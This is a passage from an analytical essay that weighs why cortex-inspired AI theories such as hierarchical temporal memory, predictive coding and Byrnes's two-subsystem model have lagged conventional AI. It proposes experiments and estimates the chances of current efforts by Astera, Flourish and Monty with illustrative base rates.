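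Some biological evidence fits this view. A 2023 study found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem, where Byrnes's theory would place most of the innate complexity. Young songbirds have dopamine cells that respond to how closely each note matches the song they are copying. The same circuits suppress this error signal when the bird sings to a mate. Marblestone concludes that AI researchers have largely mastered architectures and learning rules but have explored training signals much less.

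This account fits Blue Brain, which had no rewards or goals, and the robot Darwin VII, which learned from rewards. It is much less convincing where a cortical system and its rival had the same goal. HTM and the LSTM had to predict the same taxi counts, and the predictive coding network trained on the same labelled photographs as its backpropagation baseline. A missing hypothalamus can't explain why one system in each pair learned better. Rewards don't solve credit assignment either, because they measure how well the system did without identifying which connections to change. Marblestone also acknowledges that Byrnes's hypotheses still lack biological and algorithmic detail, so a builder would again have to supply it.

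### Would a correct theory need a childhood?

Byrnes thinks the cortex runs a more or less uniform learning algorithm that nobody has yet discovered. In a 2025 online essay, he wrote that dozens of theories about the cortex's six layers contradicted one another, and that the simulations based on them were toys with no practical use. If the theories were correct and complete, he argued, the simulations could do everything the human cortex can, including using language, inventing new sciences and running large companies.

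A commenter objected that this doesn't follow. A human brain needs about 5 to 15 years of training, with a lot of help from adults, before it can do anything of the kind. Nobody had given a simulated cortex a body and a comparable upbringing, so even the right algorithm might have produced nothing interesting.

Byrnes replied that the existing models were so basic that the people who built them knew they were incomplete, and that no environment would have led them to invent language and technology. He also doubted that a good environment would be hard to provide, because bright and curious people can teach themselves mathematics or programming from a library or the internet. The commenter answered that these people had already learned language and much else from others, and reported knowing of no brilliant person who had been a feral child. Byrnes pointed to Nicaraguan Sign Language, which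 children created without a grammatical language to copy.

Byrnes called the objection "kinda nitpicky" but changed the essay. It had said that simulations of a correct and complete theory "would be able to" do what the cortex does. The revised version says that such theories "could be turned into" simulations with those abilities. He explained that "could" allows for simulations that fail for other reasons, such as a poor training environment, bugs, slow code or badly chosen settings.

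The new wording is more accurate, but it makes a failed simulation weaker evidence against the theory behind it. Suppose a correct theory leads to an impressive simulation only if the environment, the code, the speed and the settings are all good enough, and each has an independent 70% chance of being good enough. All four would be good enough only 24% of the time (0.7⁴), so about three out of four attempts to simulate a correct theory would fail. Even with five independent attempts, there would be about a one in four chance that all of them failed.

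The commenter's objection is strongest for abilities that people take years to acquire, such as doing science, and weaker for basic vision and movement, which young animals develop without years of schooling. A builder could therefore allow for the objection by first trying to match what a rat can do. An inadequate environment also can't explain why a program loses to a rival with the same training data.

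### Successes under another name

Cortical theories may also look less successful than they are because people rename the ideas that work. Engineers modify a successful idea from brain research, teach it to students and eventually call it machine learning, while people still call the failed ideas "cortical theories". If research on the cortex produced 20 ideas and 5 became standard engineering, someone who counted only the other 15 would find no successes, even though a quarter had worked.

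Convolutional networks fit this pattern well. DeepMind's 2013 program for playing Atari games is a looser example. Asterisk describes it as partly a digital echo of two brain processes: the replay of past experiences in the hippocampus and learning from dopamine signals. But the hippocampus is outside the neocortex, and neither idea came from a grand theory of the cortex. The program is therefore more a success for neuroscience as a whole than for the grand theories.

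People can also give neuroscience too much credit. *Lessons from Neuroscience for AI* (2025) describes the attention operation in transformers as emulating the brain's "covert attention", or attending to something without looking directly at it. But according to Murray, computer scientists invented that operation without drawing on neuroscience.

This selection effect probably explains part of the poor record of individual ideas. It matters less for grand theories, because engineers have mostly adopted components, such as pooling or sparsity, rather than whole theories. A historian could measure the effect by listing the theories of the cortex published between 1970 and 1990, regardless of what happened to them later, and tracing which parts of each ended up in working AI.

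### Experiments that would separate the explanations

In most of these cases, the record doesn't show whether the theory was wrong or was good but had gaps that a programmer filled badly. Several independent teams could test this by building programs from the same written theory, with the same data and computing power. The theorist would first state which parts of the theory were essential and what result would count against them. If the programs differed greatly and some did well, underspecification would be the best explanation for the failures. If the programs were similar and all did badly, the theory would probably be wrong. If the theorist accepted the successful programs and rejected the others regardless of what each contained, the theory would be too flexible.

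The programs might also do badly because they need more computing power. The teams could check this by training their best program and a standard network with 1, 10 and 100 times the original amount. Suppose the standard network's error falls from 20% to 10% and then 5%. If the cortical program's error falls from 40% to 16% and then 6%, its error drops from twice the standard network's to 1.2 times, which would support the resources explanation. If its error falls only to 30% and then 28%, more computing power is unlikely to be enough.

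A third experiment could test the accounts based on missing brain parts and poor training. Researchers would put the cortical program and a conventional learner in identical simulated animal bodies, and vary both the richness of the surroundings and the number of innate reward signals. Both learners would probably benefit from better conditions, but the cortical program should benefit much more if poor conditions had been hiding its strengths.

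Researchers could also test whether their methods can find a learning algorithm at all. Jonas and Kording recommended testing neuroscience methods on artificial systems whose workings are already known. An engineer could train an artificial network with a secret learning rule, then give neuroscientists its connections and a recording of its activity during training. If they couldn't identify the rule, they would have little reason to expect the same methods to find the one the cortex uses.

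## What the record implies for current attempts

Several people and organisations are trying again to work out how the cortex learns, some with far more money than their predecessors had. An attempt counts as a success here if it leads to a system that matches the leading AI of its day on a broad task, such as writing software or running a household robot. This standard is higher than the one for a working AI system, which a program can meet on a narrow task, and it keeps rising as ordinary AI improves.

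### A cortex that starts from scratch

Byrnes (2026), in *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 3. Two subsystems*, offers one of the most detailed current syntheses. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem, and puts more than 90% of its volume, including the whole cortex, in the learning subsystem. In his account, the cortex learns "from scratch". Its adjustable parameters start out random, so its first outputs are useless and may only make the animal twitch. Genes provide the learning algorithm, its settings and the basic wiring, and the cortex learns the rest from experience.

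Mice show why an animal would also need a steering subsystem. A mouse runs away when a dark shape expands overhead, because the shape is often a bird. Genes can't attach that reaction to a particular cell in the visual cortex, since nothing determines in advance which cells will represent a bird. The mouse therefore has a separate, innate visual system in its brainstem that can trigger the escape directly.

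Learned ideas also have to set off innate reactions. According to Asterisk, Byrnes proposes that this happens through a large set of learned predictors called Thought Assessors. Marblestone gave Patel the example of a spider in *Adam Marblestone — AI is missing something fundamental about the brain* (December 2025). A small dark object skittering towards the body triggers an innate flinch. A predictor learns which signals from the cortex tend to come just before a flinch. Some of those signals come from cells that represent the idea of a spider, so the words "there's a spider on your back" can later produce the same alarm, although no innate circuit responds to the words themselves.

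A programmer could build this part, because every flinch supplies a correct answer to learn from. But it works only if the cortex has already learned useful concepts, and Byrnes doesn't claim to know how the cortex learns them. Byrnes's *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) describes the brain as running a "yet-to-be-invented" kind of model-based reinforcement learning, which means learning a model of the world and using it to choose actions that bring rewards. His synthesis therefore still lacks the algorithm that the grand theories were meant to provide.

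Byrnes expects that algorithm to be fairly simple because people can learn rocket engineering, although nothing like it existed while the brain was evolving. The algorithm can't depend on built-in knowledge of rockets, so it must rely on very general assumptions, such as that patterns recur and that things are made of other things. A critic replied that the genome may pack far more separate ideas into a small space than an elegant computer program would. Byrnes's argument is a good reason to doubt that the cortex needs a special algorithm for each subject, but a weaker reason to expect anyone to find the general one soon, because a simple algorithm can still be hard to discover.

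The claim that the cortex learns from scratch is at least falsifiable. Experiments showing that a newborn animal's cortex already produced useful behaviour would be strong evidence against it. Byrnes expects evolutionary psychologists such as Steven Pinker to reject the claim, because they believe evolution built specific abilities into the cortex.

In its favour, Byrnes points out that the telencephalon, which is mostly learning areas, makes up 87% of the brain in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 51% in chickens and 22% in frogs. *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain* (2026), a review of recent brain cell atlases, proposes the same two subsystems based on cell types. This evidence is consistent with a large general-purpose learner, but it doesn't identify the learning rule.

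### Predicting anything from anything

In the 2014 paper he co-wrote, Marblestone doubted whether the cortex has a single repeated circuit, but he now takes seriously the possibility that every area is a very general prediction engine. A language model is trained to predict the next word from the words before it, whereas Marblestone suggested to Patel that an area of cortex might be able to predict any part of its input from any other part, which he calls omnidirectional inference. Such an area could use a bark to predict the sight of a dog, or the sight of a dog to predict a bark or a faster heartbeat.

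This is much harder than learning one fixed prediction. With three inputs, there are six ways to divide them into a known group and a group to predict. With 20 inputs, there are more than a million. No network could train on each division separately, so a network would need a general way to hold some inputs fixed and infer the rest. The recursive cortical network and some predictive coding networks already do this on a small scale, for example when they fill in the hidden part of a picture.

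Marblestone presents this as a possibility and says nobody knows how the cortex learns. It might use a rough version of backpropagation or something quite different. He thinks neuroscience needs much better tools to answer the question, and wrote in Asterisk that testing Byrnes's ideas would probably take large brain-mapping projects and more than a few years.

Some of that mapping is under way in BRAIN CONNECTS, a programme that aims to produce a complete wiring diagram of the mouse brain, according to the NIH BRAIN Initiative's *How a Cubic Millimeter of Brain Can Change Neuroscience*. The Simons Foundation's *Andreas Tolias* describes how the Enigma Project's co-founding director, at Stanford, combines large-scale recordings with machine learning to decode the brain's algorithms and design AI from them. Better data would help rule out wrong theories, though Jonas and Kording's work on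 the microprocessor suggests that even complete data may not be enough.

### Who is paying for new attempts

Astera has the largest announced programme. It committed more than $600 million over ten years to Doris Tsao's neuroscience group (Astera, 2025), and two months later McCaleb promised more than $1 billion over the same period for Dileep George's AI work. The two sums may overlap, but the $1 billion alone comes to about $100 million a year, roughly 74 times the annual rate of the Gates Foundation's grant for Monty.

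The two teams are supposed to correct each other. Astera calls running brain-inspired models in varied real-world situations "the sharpest test our neural theories can face". That is a better plan than Blue Brain's, which included no task for its model to perform. But, as with the earlier programs, a model's success will test Tsao's theories only if the model uses them.

Marblestone told Patel that Tsao has ideas for vision systems that need less training because they start with assumptions about surfaces and how one object hides another. Similar assumptions helped George's recursive cortical network recognize letters but never made it competitive on ordinary photographs. Astera will have to show that its new assumptions remain useful when a conventional network can train on far more data.

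The start-up Flourish instead plans to reverse-engineer real neurons and build AI that uses about as much power as a laptop rather than a server rack. Its starting point sounds closer to Blue Brain's than to Byrnes's. *AI startup Flourish reportedly raises $500M round backed by Jeff Bezos* (Deutscher, 2026) covered its fundraising in June 2026, and Tech Times' *Jeff Bezos Bets On Flourish* (2026) put the company's value at $2.5 billion. To count as a success here, its system would need to match the best AI on a broad task, not just use less power.

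Monty's developers are also still working on it. The Thousand Brains Project's *2025/12* (2025) sets out their goals for 2026, which include attracting more outside contributors, building a platform and adding new capabilities.

### A base rate from seven theories

A simple way to estimate an attempt's chances is to look at how often earlier ones succeeded. Laplace's rule of succession does this without treating a short run of failures as proof that success is impossible:

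estimated chance = (successes + 1) ÷ (attempts + 2)

The seven attempts are hierarchical temporal memory, the Thousand Brains Theory, predictive coding, active inference, adaptive resonance theory, the recursive cortical network and Spaun. None has succeeded by the definition above, so the estimate is 1/9, or about 11%. If convolutional networks count as an eighth attempt, one of the eight has succeeded and the estimate rises to 2/10, or 20%.

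The lower figure is easier to defend. Convolutional networks did not come from a theory of the whole cortex, and they are on the list mainly because they worked. The list also leaves out theories that nobody turned into a program. If there were 20 of those and all counted as failures, the estimate would fall to 1/29, or about 3%.

The seven attempts were not independent either. Hawkins proposed both hierarchical temporal memory and the Thousand Brains Theory, and George worked on the first before developing the recursive cortical network. Friston built active inference around predictive coding. Grouping these related theories leaves four families, and with no successes in four, the estimated chance of success is 1/6, or about 17%. This is higher because four independent failures are weaker evidence than seven.

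Some of the attempts are also unfinished. The Thousand Brains Project merged 197 sets of changes into Monty's code in the first quarter of 2026, and predictive coding networks reached full-size ImageNet only in June of that year. If one of the seven eventually succeeded, the estimate would become 2/9, or about 22%.

A more basic weakness of Laplace's rule is that it gives a one-half chance of success when there is no record at all, which is far too generous for a plan to match the world's best AI. With only seven cases, this starting assumption still has a large effect, so 11% is a rough figure that may well be too high.

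### Weighting the five explanations

A base rate treats every failure alike, but a new attempt's chances depend on why earlier ones failed. More money would help if the earlier theories were sound but underfunded, and would do little if they were wrong. A second method is to estimate the chance that a new attempt would succeed under each explanation, multiply each chance by the probability that the explanation is the main one, and add the results.

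The numbers in this table are invented to show the method. They don't come from a survey or a statistical model.

| Main explanation | Chance of success if it is right | Weight: mixed view | Weight: sceptical view | Weight: hopeful view |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Underspecification | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Resources | 0.40 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.40 |
| Benchmark | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.05 | 0.20 |
| Wrong theory | 0.03 | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.10 |
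| Flexibility | 0.02 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| **Overall chance** | | **13%** | **8%** | **25%** |

For the mixed view, the calculation is:

0.30 × 0.10 + 0.15 × 0.40 + 0.10 × 0.30 + 0.30 × 0.03 + 0.15 × 0.02 = 0.132

A current attempt is most likely to succeed if earlier ones failed for lack of resources, because money and computing power can fix that directly. Its chance is a little lower if benchmarks missed the earlier systems' strengths, since a new system would still have to match the best AI on a broad task. If the earlier theories left out necessary steps, the problem is harder to fix, though a good synthesis might supply them. If those theories were wrong or too flexible, a new one has to succeed without much reliable guidance from them.

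Nearly half of the 13% comes from the resources explanation, even though its weight is only 15%. Anyone arguing for a much higher figure therefore needs to show that a lack of resources held back the earlier systems. The history gives limited support for that, so the hopeful view's 40% weight on resources is hard to justify.

These figures are for a single attempt, and the chance that at least one of several succeeds is higher. Five attempts, each with an independent 13% chance, would have about a 51% chance of at least one success. But the same obstacle may face all five, and if one explanation applies to every attempt, the mixed view gives about 40%. The true figure could be lower still, because current attempts also share people and ideas. For example, Marblestone told Patel that Byrnes works for Astera, so Byrnes's synthesis and Astera's programme are not entirely independent.

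### What Hawkins, Byrnes and Millidge expect

Hawkins has been the most confident. *Jeff Hawkins on neuromorphic AGI within 20 years* (Byrnes, 2019) summarises a podcast interview with Hawkins, who believed that he had the right framework for understanding the cortex and that only details remained. He thought that if AI researchers adopted it, they should be able to build machines with human-like intelligence in less than 20 years, or by 2039.

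The condition makes this forecast hard to score. Most AI researchers did not adopt the framework, so if the forecast fails in 2039, Hawkins could blame them. Monty's limited abilities in 2026 don't prove him wrong, but they suggest slow progress if the hard part was finished in 2019. Byrnes was impressed by Hawkins but cautious even then, because there were "way too many people who claim to understand the secrets of the brain".

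Byrnes's own forecast is much less definite. In the January 2026 revision of his series, he expects superintelligent AI based on brain-like algorithms in 5 to 25 years, and adds that it might take more than 25 or less than 5. This reflects real uncertainty about when somebody will discover the missing algorithm, but because almost any date would fit the forecast, it provides little evidence for or against his synthesis.

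Byrnes thinks a builder needs only a small part of the steering subsystem, perhaps a drive to explore and another to pay attention to people and speech. Once researchers have the complete algorithm, he expects programming, debugging and scaling to take only a couple more years. He also guesses that the world will already have enough chips and electricity to run the equivalent of hundreds of millions of brain-like AIs. If he is right, the main obstacle has been the lack of a correct and complete theory, much more than a shortage of engineers or computers.

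Beren Millidge, whose research connected predictive coding with backpropagation, thinks machine learning has already found many of the secrets of the cortex. In his view, the general recipe is to train a large network to predict its input, and engineers found it without a finished theory of the brain. He once thought understanding the brain would be necessary or very useful for building artificial general intelligence, but by 2023 he had concluded that scale, simple objectives and backpropagation would probably be enough.

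The success of large language models supports the second half of Millidge's view, that engineers can do without neuroscience. The first half is harder to establish. Two systems can both learn by prediction and still use different learning rules, and Millidge thinks researchers have made almost no progress on how the brain assigns credit. Supporters say that several alternatives to the transformer perform about as well but not much better, which suggests that scale matters more than architectural details. Critics answer that these alternatives may share a limitation that the cortex doesn't have.

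If Millidge is right about both halves, a synthesis could describe the cortex correctly and still fail by the definition used here, because it would mostly consist of methods engineers already use. It might still help save energy, since Astera puts the brain's power use at roughly 20 watts. Millidge expects brain-like algorithms on specialised chips to become important, but only after conventional hardware has produced artificial general intelligence.

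### Can cheap programming test the resources explanation?

AI coding agents, which write, run and correct programs with limited human help, have made theories much easier to implement. Small teams can now try work that they had to postpone. An agent could speed up Monty's object search, for instance, or compile the predictive coding network trained on ImageNet. If a shortage of programmers was the main problem, cortical systems should start to catch up soon.

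Agents that make programming easier remove only one of the shortages. Training a large network still takes a lot of computing power, and an agent can't supply an analogue chip that nobody has manufactured. Agents also help conventional AI researchers, so a cortical system has to improve faster than its rivals to narrow the gap.

Agents also make it easier to hide the gaps in a theory. An agent asked to implement an incomplete theory of the cortex has to fill in the missing steps, and it may well do so with standard machine learning. Researchers would need to list the agent's additions and run ablations to see whether the theory contributed anything.

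When programming takes little effort, a team can build the same theory many times, which is necessary to test whether the theory is underspecified. But the team might report only the best version. If each of 50 versions independently had a 5% chance of beating a baseline by luck, the chance that at least one did would be 92%. The best version would therefore need to beat the baseline again on a test that the team did not use to choose it.

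A fair test of the resources explanation would give the best of these programs as much computing power as a strong conventional system. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that there is an 80% chance that at least one program clearly narrows the gap if resources were the main obstacle, and a 10% chance if they weren't. Starting from the mixed view, a positive result would raise the weight on the resources explanation from 15% to 59%, and the overall chance of success from 13% to 27%. A negative result would lower them to 4% and 10%.

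The negative result would change less, because people who hold the mixed view already expect it. It would still make it much harder to blame the next cortical system's failure on a lack of money or engineering.
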